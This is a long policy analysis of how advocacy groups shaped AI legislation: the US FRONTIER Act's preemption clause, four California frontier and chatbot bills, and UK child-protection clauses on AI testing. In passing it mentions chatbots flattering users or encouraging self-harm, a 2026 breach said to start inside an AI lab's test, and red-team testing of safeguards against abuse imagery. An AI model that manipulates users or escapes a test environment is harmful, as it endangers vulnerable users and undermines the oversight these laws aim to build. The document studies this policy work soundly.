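The sponsors narrowed the subject of the preemption clause but dropped its time limit. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a specialist AI group, welcomed some of the changes and objected to others. ARI's president, Brad Carson, pointed out in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the bill would displace state laws at once, while the private audit market meant to replace them would take years to set up.

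The closest documented link between an objection and the new text involves Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group that works on technology policy. It opposed the June draft, objecting that the preemption clause reached too far, and offered to work with the sponsors. The sponsors narrowed the clause, and Public Knowledge then backed the July bill. *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act “the best proposal (so far)”*, from Lori Trahan's office, quotes her as saying the office "took their criticisms seriously and worked with them".

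This is good evidence, but it comes from a sponsor who wanted to publicise a convert. Others had also asked for the same change, so it is hard to tell how much Public Knowledge contributed. The Institute for Law & AI, a specialist group, for example, wanted narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers. Public Knowledge also has a senior lawyer who writes about frontier AI, which makes it a domain group with AI staff. Its success supports having a working relationship with a bill's sponsors, but is weaker evidence of what a group without such a lawyer could have done.

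The letter from the 130 groups asked Congress to reject the bill, and the sponsors revised it, but it is unclear what the letter contributed. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Jay Obernolte's office, Representative Scott Peters, a co-sponsor, credited "input from researchers, experts, and civil society advocates" but didn't mention the letter. The letter may have shown the sponsors that leaving the draft unchanged would be politically damaging, while groups such as Public Knowledge told them what to change.

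### The September letter, demand by demand

The twenty organisations that wrote to the Senate's leaders on 16 September had a bill they could try to influence. Six days earlier, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) had reported that senators from both parties might introduce an AI safety bill as early as that week.

Twelve of the twenty signatories have missions that are not specific to AI. Three are consumer bodies (Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and Public Knowledge) and two work on children and young people online (Common Sense Media and Design It For Us). The other seven are the Institute for Family Studies, Common Cause, Common Defense, Issue One, the Tech Oversight Project, Demand Progress Action and Economic Security Project Action. Several of the twelve have people who work on AI or regularly campaign on technology, which means that far fewer than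 twelve are strictly non-specialist. No union or faith organisation signed.

The Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research organisation that studies marriage and family life, is the least expected signatory. It signed alongside progressive groups such as Public Citizen, and a Republican office could reasonably learn more from its signature than from that of another AI safety group. The institute already had experience in technology policy, however, having worked on children and social media for years. Its signature shows that some social conservatives supported binding AI rules, but not that the institute changed any of the bills.

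The letter, published by ARI (2026), contained three minimum demands. The table compares them with the three main frontier AI bills in Congress at the start of December, using Hashim and colleagues' descriptions.

| Demand | Revised FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding safety standards set by government | Not met | Partly met: companies need approval before releasing a model | Met |
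| Mandatory, independent audits | Met in outline, through independent verification organisations | Met in outline, through independent verification organisations | Met by another method: government evaluators test the models |
| A federal floor that states can exceed | Met in outline | Met | Met |

The bills differ most clearly on the first demand. The SAFE AI Act would require models to meet standards set by the government. The MONITOR Act's approval requirement would also give the government the final decision, but a power to approve models is not quite the same as a set of published standards.

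The July version of FRONTIER came closer to this demand than the revised bill's score might suggest. According to its *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), from Lori Trahan's office, it gave a new under secretary of commerce 180 days to set minimum requirements for companies' safety frameworks. But it defined risk mitigation as acceptable when a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Carson objected that this left AI companies to do the cost-benefit analysis themselves.

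The value of an audit requirement depends largely on its details, such as who hires the auditor and when testing happens. The July bill required an annual independent audit of large developers and continuing assessment of the very largest. The government would license the assessors, but each developer would hire its own. The sponsors evidently saw a risk in this, because they required the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, to report every year on the assessors' independence from the industry. The September signatories also wanted models examined before companies used them internally. The SAFE AI Act would provide for tests before both internal and external deployment.

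The third demand has been the most successful. None of the three bills would displace stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues call "a remarkable shift". This demand also has the longest history, because unions, consumer groups and state officials had been defending state laws since the 2025 moratorium.

The scores apply to texts that could still change. The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft, and most of its measures would not start for 18 months. Trahan had not released the full text of her revised bill by 29 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

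### How much the election explains

In November, Trahan switched to "floor preemption", which displaces only state laws weaker than the federal rule. This met the letter's third demand, but the letter was addressed to the Senate, and Trahan sits in the House. She also switched about two weeks after the midterms, with Democrats due to take over both chambers in January (HPPR, *Energy permitting overhaul headed to Trump means faster reviews*, 2026).

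The election is a strong rival explanation. In July Trahan was working in a Republican House, and three of the bill's six sponsors were Republicans. Obernolte, the most important of them, had long wanted preemption and had supported the 2025 moratorium. After the election Trahan could expect a Democratic majority, so she had less to lose by dropping the clause. Obernolte has not formally signed on to the revised bill, although Trahan says they are still talking. His absence is what one would expect if his support had depended on preemption.

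The election helps to explain why Trahan could move in November, but not so much why she chose a floor. Opponents of the June draft had helped to put that idea at the centre of the argument, so the groups may have influenced her choice even if they had no part in making it possible. To credit the September letter separately, we would need to know whether her office had begun work on a floor before the vote, or whether it used the signatories' arguments in that work.

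The new wording may make the bill harder to enact. A Democratic Congress would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto, and his administration has asked for a light national standard. WLRN reported that in September he dismissed AI leaders' calls for regulation and called the claim that AI will destroy the world a "hoax". Of the three main bills, only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican backer.

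Companies also have a substantive objection to a federal floor. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, argues that inconsistent state rules are especially costly for small businesses and could lead some services to leave a state (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). A floor would let many of those differences remain. It would also require someone to decide whether a state law is more protective than the federal one, which is easy if the state law only shortens a reporting deadline but difficult if it has stricter reporting rules and weaker audits.

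### The carve-out problem

A carve-out exempts a named subject from a wider rule. Child safety is an obvious choice because it has supporters in both parties. The exemption can be worth having, but it can also remove the most popular objection to a bill that could still override state laws on frontier AI.

Suppose 60 of 100 senators oppose a preemption bill. Thirty-five want states to regulate frontier models, and the other 25 only want states to protect children. The sponsor adds an exception for child-safety laws. If this satisfies the 25, opposition falls to 35 and the bill can pass, even though the sponsor has conceded nothing on frontier models.

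Section 9 of the July FRONTIER Act would bar states from placing new duties on AI developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports. The official summary lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of the laws this ban targets. Section 9 would also preserve "laws protecting minors", so a children's charity that read only that part could conclude that the bill left state protections alone.

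Earlier texts had similar exceptions:

| Text | What it offered on child safety | What it left exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Cruz and Blackburn's compromise, June 2025 | An exemption for child-safety laws, but with the disputed "burden" condition | State AI laws outside the exemptions, for five years |
| Executive order, December 2025 | An instruction not to propose preempting child-safety laws | Existing state AI laws, through lawsuits and the loss of broadband money |
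| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Preservation of CSAM laws and rules on deployed products | State laws on model development, including frontier-safety laws |

Politicians used the exception to defend the wider bill. When the June draft came out, Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, said it would create a national standard for model development while "preserving the ability of states and parents to protect children". Her statement was fair but didn't mention what would happen to the state frontier-safety laws.

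Utah's HB 286 shows how hard it can be to keep child protection and public safety apart. The bill would have required large AI developers to publish a public safety plan and, for popular chatbots that children might use, a child protection plan. In February 2026 the White House told a state Senate leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, even though it included protections for children. The bill later died in the state Senate. If HB 286 had become law, Section 9 could have overridden the public safety plan requirement while leaving the child protection plan requirement in place.

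The known carve-outs have not yet clearly split the child-safety groups from everyone else. These groups rejected the 2025 compromise, but its exception was poorly worded, so their rejection doesn't show how they would have responded to a good one. The July 2026 bill is a better test because it preserved laws protecting minors without the "burden" condition. Common Sense Media and Design It For Us, a youth-led campaign for online safety, still signed the September letter asking Congress to protect state laws more generally. The signatories even left further child-safety rules for chatbots out of their minimum demands.

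Those two groups follow technology policy closely. A children's charity with no AI staff might accept the exception and stop there, which would not necessarily be wrong if child safety is its whole mission. There is also a reasonable case for dividing the work. Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote the Utah bill, thinks states should keep authority over children's online safety, deepfakes and fraud, while the federal government deals with catastrophic risks that cross state lines.

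Whether that division is safe depends on how strong the federal rules are and when they start. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute praised the July bill overall but wanted Congress to leave state laws in force until their federal replacements were ready. A children's charity could ask for the same without taking a position on computing thresholds or audit design.

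## Case evidence from California: four bills compared

California passed some of the state laws that Congress has tried to override, and many of the largest AI companies are based there. In 2024 and 2025 its governor, the Democrat Gavin Newsom, ruled on four bills that outside groups had fought over. SB 1047 and SB 53 dealt with catastrophic risks from frontier models. AB 1064 and SB 243 dealt with children's use of companion chatbots, AI systems that can keep up a human-like relationship with a user. Newsom vetoed one bill in each pair and signed the other. Because he made all four decisions within 13 months, the bills allow a rough comparison of how much outside support mattered.

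### Frontier models: SB 1047 and SB 53

SB 1047, by state senator Scott Wiener, covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), required a developer, before training began, to protect the model from theft, be able to shut it down completely, and write a safety protocol with a testing procedure. It also barred developers from releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of causing or materially enabling a critical harm. The definition of critical harm covered much the same weapons, cyberattacks and unsupervised crimes as SB 53's catastrophic risk, but required mass casualties or, for cyberattacks and crimes, at least $500 million of damage.

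The bill also required developers to have an independent audit every year from 2026. Amendments described in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* would have started the audits in 2028, so the bill became stricter on this point as it moved through the legislature.

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action sponsored SB 1047, which in California means that they helped to promote it from the start. The list of allies in their statement, *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), includes the unions SEIU, UFCW and the Iron Workers, the performers' union SAG-AFTRA, the National Organization for Women, Parents Together and the Latino Community Foundation. More than 4,000 supporters phoned Governor Newsom's office in September 2024. Over 125 actors, directors and musicians signed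 a letter to him, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Mark Hamill, Jane Fonda, J.J. Abrams urge Gov. Newsom* (2024).

Meta, OpenAI, the trade group Chamber of Progress and the state chamber of commerce, CalChamber, opposed the bill, as did several Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi. The final votes were 48 to 16 in the Assembly and 30 to 9 in the Senate (CalChamber, 2024).

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected that it covered models based on their cost and computing power, although smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also thought it applied strict standards to even the most basic uses of a large model, whether or not the model was deployed in a high-risk setting. But he agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

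Wiener replied that he would have welcomed this input while there was still time to change the bill. The coalition had won over the legislature but had not found out, or had not been able to find out, what the governor wanted. Newsom told the Los Angeles Times that his decision on a bill like this "depends on who the last person on the call was". If he meant it, a public letter was much less likely to sway him than a phone call. The Hollywood letter also included the reminder that "we voted for you", which gave him information about his supporters but not about whether the bill would work.

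SAG-AFTRA had more success on its own subject. A week before the letter, Newsom had signed bills that gave actors more protection over digital copies of themselves. Those bills were narrower, so the comparison is loose, but it fits the expectation that a group has more effect on clauses about subjects it knows.

Wiener introduced SB 53 in 2025. Two of the earlier sponsors, Encode and Economic Security California Action, backed him again, and this time Anthropic endorsed the bill. Newsom had meanwhile appointed an expert working group on frontier models, which recommended more transparency. SB 53 relies on published safety frameworks and incident reports. It doesn't require an outside audit or a shutdown capability, or ban the release of a dangerous model. *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the loss of safety and liability provisions to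 lobbying by technology companies.

Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, a year after vetoing SB 1047, and said that the new bill balanced public protection with the growth of the industry. His veto message does not fully explain the change, because he criticised SB 1047 in it for regulating only the largest models, and SB 53 uses the same computing threshold. The more important difference is probably that SB 53 requires much less of companies.

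### Chatbots: AB 1064 and SB 243

Common Sense Media sponsored AB 1064, which Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan wrote. The original version would have required developers to put their products through a safety audit. Danny Weiss, the group's chief advocacy officer, preferred it to the "watered-down" bill that later reached the governor, according to Transformer's *Why pressure on AI child safety could also address frontier risks*.

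The later version would have banned companies from offering minors a companion chatbot that was "foreseeably capable" of behaviour such as encouraging self-harm or violence or engaging in sexually explicit conversation. KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety* reports that lobbyists for OpenAI and other technology interests opposed it. Newsom vetoed the bill in October 2025 because it could "unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors' use of chatbots. That concern was reasonable, because a general-purpose model can produce almost any text and a company would find it very hard to show that a harmful answer was not foreseeable.

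Hours earlier he had signed SB 243, by state senator Steve Padilla. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026) summarises SB 243's requirements. Companies must have a protocol for chatbot users who express suicidal thoughts, and must disclose that the chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person might be misled. If they know a user is a minor, they must also remind the user at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures to keep sexually explicit images out of the conversation. Anyone injured by a violation can sue.

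Megan Garcia, who had opposed the federal moratorium after her son's death, backed SB 243. Early versions of the bill required an independent audit. The trade group TechNet told the committee that legislators removed this requirement after the industry explained the costs and the risk of exposing company secrets.

### What the four outcomes say about endorsements

| Bill | Main duties | Outside groups | Main amendments | Newsom's decision and reason |
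|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (2024) | Testing, yearly audit, shutdown capability, no release of unreasonably dangerous models | For: unions, performers, women's and parents' groups, AI safety groups. Against: CalChamber, Meta, OpenAI | Audits brought forward from 2028 to 2026 | Vetoed: targets model size rather than actual risk |
| SB 53 (2025) | Publish and follow a safety framework, report incidents | For: Encode, Economic Security California Action, Anthropic. Technology companies lobbied to weaken it | Safety and liability provisions dropped | Signed: balances safety and growth |
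| AB 1064 (2025) | No companion chatbots for minors if harmful behaviour is foreseeable | For: Common Sense Media. Against: OpenAI and industry groups | Safety audit dropped | Vetoed: could become a total ban |
| SB 243 (2025) | Suicide protocol, AI notices, limits on sexual content for minors | For: Megan Garcia. Industry groups lobbied against an audit | Audit dropped | Signed: a framework to build on |

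The bill with the widest known support among unions, performers, women's groups and parents' groups failed, so a broad coalition was not enough. In both pairs, Newsom signed the bill that required less of companies. Neither bill he signed requires an outside audit.

The table does not show that endorsements are useless. It covers only four bills, and stronger bills also attract stronger opposition, so it cannot show whether Newsom acted on his own views or on views that companies persuaded him to adopt. If campaigners work hardest on the bills most likely to be vetoed, their support will look harmful even when it helps. The table also records only whether Newsom signed each bill. Endorsements may have helped SB 1047 through the legislature, and the campaign for it may have made it harder for Newsom to reject a milder bill the following year.

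Business opposition was not decisive either. Of the bills opposed by CalChamber that reached Newsom in 2024, he vetoed 21 and signed 30. CalChamber still listed the SB 1047 veto among its advocates' "major policy wins", a claim that needs the same scrutiny as a charity's claim to have influenced policy.

### Common Sense Media's deal with OpenAI

Common Sense Media, a domain group with AI staff, then bargained directly with an AI company. This is the best-documented case of a child-safety group doing so. *Inside the Race to Protect Children from AI* (Mackie, 2026) quotes the group's head of tech policy advocacy and cites the group's finding that 72% of teenagers had used AI companions.

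After the veto, the group proposed a ballot measure with rules similar to those in AB 1064. In December 2025, OpenAI proposed a rival measure that mostly repeated SB 243. Under the terms of each, the one with more "yes" votes would win, according to CalMatters' *OpenAI, childrens’ advocates join forces on California initiative to protect kids* (2026). On 9 January 2026, Common Sense Media (2026) announced that it and OpenAI had merged their proposals.

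The joint measure would have required companies to estimate users' ages, banned advertising aimed at children, and stopped chatbots from simulating romantic relationships with them. It also included independent child-safety audits, with the results going to the state attorney general. Common Sense Media gave up a proposed ban on minors using chatbots capable of erotic conversation, along with an unrelated ban on smartphones in schools.

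There is a good case for this kind of bargain. OpenAI had lobbied against AB 1064, and its own measure added little to existing law. Three months after the veto, OpenAI accepted the kind of outside audit that the industry had kept out of SB 243. The group had leverage because voters might have passed its stricter version. The deal also spared the group a campaign that it could easily have lost. In 2020, companies such as Uber and DoorDash spent $200 million on a successful ballot measure about gig work, according to CalMatters. A governor who worries about driving companies away also has less reason to veto a rule that the best-known company has accepted.

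Other child-safety and technology groups disliked both the terms and the method. More than two dozen organisations, including Encode AI and the Center for Humane Technology, asked OpenAI to withdraw the measure. According to Decrypt, they complained that it defined harm too narrowly, limited enforcement and made it harder for families to bring claims. Children Now, a California children's charity, later wrote that the measure had "numerous loopholes".

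Mistakes in the measure would also have been hard to fix, because changing it after a "yes" vote would have taken two-thirds of the legislature, according to LAist. One advocate suggested that this was why OpenAI wanted a deal. Padilla called the agreement a significant breakthrough but worried about how hard it would be to make changes later.

A more general problem is that a company can choose which group to negotiate with, and that group can then trade away something that others with the same mission consider essential. Common Sense Media gave up the ban on sexually explicit chatbots in this way. The other groups had no vote on it, although the public would probably have taken Common Sense Media's name as a sign that child-safety groups approved.

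Common Sense Media and OpenAI halted the measure before it reached the ballot.

### How the legislature rewrote the deal

Legislators then used the measure's framework for two parallel bills, SB 1119 and AB 2023. Newsom signed SB 1119 on 10 September 2026. It is known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after long conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI supported the bill. *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Amazon all took part in sometimes heated negotiations over the text.

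The bill changed a good deal over the summer. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection recorded what each group wanted at a hearing on 1 July, and National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements* describes the law as signed. The table compares what each group wanted with the signed law.

| Request | Who made it | Text before the hearing | Signed law |
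|---|---|---|---|
| Ban simulated intimacy, affection and friendship | CFT (a teachers' union), with similar requests from Parent Collective and the Children's Advocacy Institute | No specific ban | Companies must try to prevent simulated romance and encouragement of emotional reliance; friendship is not listed |
| Audit less often | Oakland Privacy; industry groups called audits burdensome | Every year | Every two years after the first audit |
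| Spare smaller companies | American Innovators Network, which represents start-ups | No exemption by size | Some audit duties waived until 2032 for companies with under $500 million in revenue |
| Replace the vague ban on "excessively sycophantic" answers | CalChamber's coalition and American Innovators Network | Ban tied to answers that increase engagement | Ban on excessive praise or flattery |
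| Reduce legal exposure | CalChamber's coalition and TechNet | Families could seek punitive damages | Families can seek actual damages and legal costs |

The first row is the most useful for non-specialist groups. CFT works on schools, and it made its support conditional on one clause about how chatbots treat children. The California Legislature's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* shows that the Children's Advocacy Institute, a legal centre at the University of San Diego, had opposed the bill at an earlier stage. By July, the institute was offering its support in return for amendments. The final text moved towards the two groups' positions. A conditional endorsement gives a legislator a reason to change the text, and a group loses that bargaining power if it endorses a bill unconditionally.

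Even so, it is hard to say how much the union contributed. The committee's staff suggested that Padilla address these requests, and the abandoned ballot measure had included a ban on simulated romance, so OpenAI had accepted the idea in January. Companies also got much of what they wanted.

The audit has a similar history. It dropped out of both chatbot bills in 2025, returned in the ballot deal and became law in 2026. This is the best argument that the deal achieved something, although 42 state attorneys general had asked AI companies for independent audits in December 2025, a month before the deal. Newsom had also promised a new chatbot bill when he vetoed AB 1064, and the Raine family's lawsuit kept up the pressure. Some version of Adam's Law would probably have passed without Common Sense Media's deal, though perhaps without the audit and with OpenAI opposed.

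The critics probably deserve some credit as well. They wanted the legislature to handle the subject, and it did. The teachers' union and the parents' groups could therefore ask for amendments, which they could not have done if voters had been given a finished text to accept or reject.

### Whether child-safety rules also reduce frontier risks

Some campaigners hope that rules to protect children will make AI safer in general. If they are right, a children's charity could help reduce the risk of an AI-assisted bioweapon without working on bioweapons. Whether a rule has this wider effect depends largely on how it works.

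A rule on a harm prohibits a product from doing something specific, such as manipulating a child into emotional dependence. A rule on a process requires the company to look for problems, for instance by testing a product or having it audited before release. Weiss argues for the second kind by comparing AI to a child's car seat. A manufacturer has to test a new seat, and nobody can use it if the test shows that a child would fly through the window. He thinks that asking what harm an AI product does, and how to stop it, would benefit adults as well as children.

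Sonia Livingstone, a social psychologist at the London School of Economics, also prefers safety by design, because it can deal with risks nobody has thought of yet. She adds that adults are just as vulnerable to flattery and manipulation, so they would benefit from many of the same protections.

Both arguments are convincing about process rules in general, but testers mostly find what they look for. An auditor who checks whether a chatbot flirts with 14-year-olds will not learn whether the underlying model can help a chemist make a nerve agent. Testing for that requires different questions and experts, and often secure facilities.

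The four California bills vary a lot in this respect:

| Text | Would it catch weapons misuse? | Would it catch loss of control? |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Yes: testing, audit and a ban on unreasonably risky release | Yes: the same duties cover crimes by a model acting with little oversight, and the developer must be able to shut the model down |
| SB 53 | Partly: the developer must describe and follow its own safeguards, and report incidents | Partly, through the same duties |
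| AB 1064, original version | Only if the safety audit covered it | Only if the safety audit covered it |
| AB 1064, as vetoed | Hardly: it covered chatbots that encourage a minor to commit violence | No |
| SB 243 | No | No |

Adam's Law comes closer than SB 243 because it contains process rules. Companies must assess risks before they release a new or substantially changed companion chatbot, and audits begin by 2029 for products already on the market. But both duties concern risks to children, and terrorists are usually adults, so a company can comply without assessing what its model would tell a terrorist.

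The law also doesn't cover some of the settings where loss of control is most likely to begin. California's definition of a companion chatbot excludes systems for internal productivity, so it would not normally include an agent that a company uses for its own research. The 2026 breach of Hugging Face, for example, began inside one of OpenAI's tests, with no child involved. Anthropic, which makes some of the most capable models, avoided most of the law's duties because it doesn't allow users under 18.

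Child-safety rules could help in three more plausible ways. One is by reducing manipulation, which the EU's code of practice counts among the systemic risks of general-purpose models. Adam's Law lets a company skip age checks if it gives every user the protections meant for children. A company that did this would have to limit flattery and emotional dependence for adults too.

Another route is through the auditors. In September 2026 Newsom also signed laws requiring the state to set rules for independent organisations that evaluate the safety of AI models, and to keep a registry of AI auditors, according to Education Week's *New California Laws Aim to Protect Kids From Social Media* (2026). The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* describes the registry bill as applying to any independent audit of an AI system that state law requires. Child-safety audits could therefore give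 the state some practice in supervising audit firms before California requires audits for catastrophic risks. They could also give new firms regular work, though that work alone would not teach the firms to test for bioweapons.

Last, attention to child safety may carry over to frontier models, but California offers little evidence that it does. Transformer cites a poll in which 90% of Americans wanted Congress to put protecting children from AI ahead of growth in the technology sector. Weiss says, perhaps rightly, that concern for children has made safety part of a debate that used to be about beating China. In California, Newsom signed both a frontier law and a chatbot law in 2025, but he had called for action on catastrophic risks a year before the chatbot bills reached him.

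Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, worries that dealing with children separately could lead to a patchwork of laws that target different risks in different ways and leave gaps between them. The June text of SB 1119 shows how this could happen. It would have required companies to delete a child's conversations within 48 hours by default. This would have protected privacy, but it could also have stopped a company from noticing that a teenager had been planning an attack over several weeks. The signed law instead requires companies to turn off the chatbot's long-term memory by default and to keep relevant records in some cases of self-harm.

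Brundage would prefer federal transparency and audit rules for frontier developers that also cover risks to children. A children's charity could support this by asking for child-safety tests in a frontier bill, while specialists write the tests for weapons and loss of control. Utah's HB 286, which failed, combined child safety and frontier risks in roughly this way.

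## Case evidence from the United Kingdom: child-protection expertise and the missing AI bill

The UK has no general AI law. Labour came to power in 2024 promising rules for the most powerful models, but it had not published a bill by December 2026. The Crime and Policing Act 2026, a broad law that also covers subjects such as antisocial behaviour and protests, does include several AI clauses that child-protection campaigners wanted. Ministers accepted some of the campaigners' requests and refused others on the same subject, in the same bill and within a few months, so it is easier here than in most cases to see what kind of request a government will grant.

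### A safety test that could be a crime

Developers test a model's safeguards by trying to get past them. To check whether a chatbot will explain how to build a bomb, a tester can ask it and read the answer. But UK law makes it a crime to create or possess child sexual abuse material (CSAM), including AI-generated images, so a tester who got past the safeguards could have committed an offence. According to the UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025), companies were "legally blocked" from such testing or took a significant legal risk. They could not find out when their safeguards failed or check whether a repair had worked.

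The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) is a British charity that finds child sexual abuse material (CSAM) online and has it removed. It is one of a few organisations in the world licensed to search for the material, according to the BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* (2025). Its analysts see what offenders make and read what they write to each other about AI tools. AI companies and officials can't easily get this information themselves.

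The IWF is best described as a domain group with AI staff. Its chief technology officer gives evidence on AI models, and it publishes its own research on AI imagery.

### From casework to a clause

In February 2025 the home secretary, Yvette Cooper, announced plans to ban AI models that offenders had adapted to make child sexual abuse material, as well as guides to making it with AI. The images were already illegal, but the adapted models were not. The Internet Watch Foundation had campaigned for both bans.

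On 27 March Dan Sexton, the Internet Watch Foundation's chief technology officer, gave evidence to the MPs examining the bill. He said the charity had found 128 models in one instance, each trained on a particular victim so that offenders could make more images of that person (Internet Watch Foundation, *AI giving offenders ‘DIY child sexual abuse’ tool*, 2025).

The UK government announced the testing power on 12 November 2025 in *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025). The IWF released new figures the same day, and the government put them in its headline. Reports of AI-generated CSAM had risen from 199 between January and October 2024 to 426 in the same months of 2025.

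A "report" is a webpage, which may contain one image or many. Although reports rose, the number of AI images and videos fell from 6,459 to 5,560, according to a note at the end of the government's announcement. The number in the most severe category grew from 2,621 to 3,086. These figures are better evidence that the material was becoming more severe than that the amount of it had doubled.

The evidence that the IWF influenced the Act is strongest for the two bans. In the UK government factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), the Home Office cited the 128 victim-specific models to explain the ban on adapted models, and guides that the IWF had discovered in 2023 to explain the ban on guides. The charity had found specific evidence of a gap in the law, which Parliament then closed. Police evidence might have led to the same result, but the Home Office chose to rely on the IWF's.

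The link to the testing power is weaker. In the IWF's account of the March hearing, Sexton talked about the bans and did not raise legal protection for testers. Before November, the bill already let ministers authorise tests of tools suspected of being CSAM generators. The November amendment extended this power to extreme pornography, intimate images made without consent and advice on grooming, according to *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (Hanson, 2025). Much of what it added concerns adults and so falls outside the IWF's main work.

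AI companies also had an interest in the change, since it could protect their staff from prosecution. It is unclear who first asked for the wider power. The IWF probably helped by making the problem visible and by being an organisation ministers could trust to do the tests. It already had a good reputation in government. In April 2025 a technology minister called its work "vital" in the House of Lords, according to the Internet Watch Foundation's *Minister praises IWF's 'vital' work as Peers discuss rising threats* (2025).

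### What the Act allows

Under section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), the secretary of state "may by regulations provide defences to relevant offences" for authorised testers. These testers may investigate whether a technology was made or adapted to produce prohibited material, or whether it could produce such material, so their work can include image generators and chatbots that nobody designed for abuse.

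The section does not name any organisation. When ministers announced the power, they said they would be able to designate AI developers and charities such as the IWF. They could also authorise government staff. Regulations may set conditions for testers, require them to pay fees and make it an offence to break the conditions. A small charity might struggle to pay the fees and meet the security requirements.

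The power has been in force since 29 June 2026, but that did not by itself make any test legal. Several things have to happen first:

1. The secretary of state drafts regulations, consulting the Scottish and Northern Irish authorities where the subject is devolved.
2. Both Houses of Parliament approve them.
3. The secretary of state authorises particular testers.

Even then, section 111 does not require a company to test its model or to give an outside tester access.

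The Act's other AI provisions are also coming into force at different times. A ban on making or supplying nudification tools, which produce fake intimate images of real people, took effect on 29 June. The ban on CSAM generators, the clause most closely tied to the IWF's evidence, was still not in force in August.

### Why the charities want testing to be compulsory

The National Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Children (NSPCC), a large British children's charity, welcomed the testing power, but Rani Govender, its policy manager for child safety online, told the BBC that testing "cannot be optional" and that developers should have a legal duty to do it. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) took the same position in *AI-generated child sexual abuse* (2026), which asked for an AI bill with mandatory assessment before a system goes on the market.

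Their concern is reasonable, because the companies with the weakest safeguards have the least reason to volunteer for a test that would show the consequences, especially if they advertise a lack of restrictions. The IWF quoted one offender who was delighted by how "uncensored" a particular model was.

There is also a case for starting with permission, since a duty to test makes little sense until companies can test legally. The government also planned to convene experts to work out how to stop illegal images from leaking and how to protect the researchers who would have to look at them. Both problems would be harder if every developer had to test at once. These are reasons to delay a duty, but they don't show that testing should stay voluntary forever.

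Baroness Kidron, an online safety campaigner who sits in the House of Lords without a party, tried to add a duty to the same bill. She moved a first version in November 2025, according to *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025) in Hansard, Parliament's official record. The later version, amendment 209, would have required the provider of any online service, including a large language model, to assess whether people could use it to make child abuse images. A provider that found a risk would have had two working days to report it to Ofcom, the communications regulator, according to Hansard's *Report (2nd Day)* (2026). It would then have had 14 days to reduce the risk, and the National Crime Agency would have dealt with companies outside Ofcom's remit, according to Westminster Brief's *Crime and Policing Bill*.

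The Lords rejected the amendment on 2 March 2026 by 145 votes to 121. The voting list in the UK Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill* (2026) shows that the vote largely followed party lines. Labour peers cast 139 of the votes against, and only two voted in favour. The amendment's supporters included 49 crossbenchers, who belong to no party, and 47 Liberal Democrats, but only 11 Conservatives.

Kidron therefore had wide support among peers whom the government could not instruct, and almost none in the governing party. Members of the US Congress can sometimes remove a clause against their leaders' wishes, as Marsha Blackburn helped do with the moratorium on state AI laws. A British campaigner usually needs to persuade the minister, because the government can normally rely on its own party's votes.

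### Grok and the chatbot amendment

The Online Safety Act 2023 requires many online services to protect users from illegal content. Lawmakers wrote it mainly for search engines and services where users share content with each other. A chatbot can fall outside the Act if it talks only to its own user, does not search several websites and does not generate pornography, according to Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime with new duties* (2026).

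Campaigners were already trying to close this gap in 2025. By November the Children's Commissioner, the public official who speaks for children in England, had backed an amendment from Kidron that would have held generative AI services to the same standard as other platforms. She also backed an amendment from Baroness Bertin, a Conservative peer, to ban nudification software. Baroness Berger, a Labour peer, was among those who spoke in favour of the chatbot amendments, according to Hansard's *Crime and Policing Bill*.

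In January 2026, xAI's chatbot, Grok, caused an international outcry after weeks of producing sexualised images of women and children at the request of users on the social network X. Ofcom opened a formal investigation into X. On 16 February, then prime minister Keir Starmer promised to make chatbot providers comply with the Online Safety Act's duties on illegal content, as Ziady reports in *AI chatbots to face strict online safety rules in UK*.

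The amendment that followed was weaker than the promise. It gave the secretary of state a power to impose duties on chatbot providers later by regulation, but imposed none itself. Ministers said they needed time to consult and that AI was changing too fast for detailed definitions in a statute. Kidron objected that the amendment "creates powers, but offers no promise of protection", and that it gave one minister too much freedom to rewrite a law that Parliament had debated for years.

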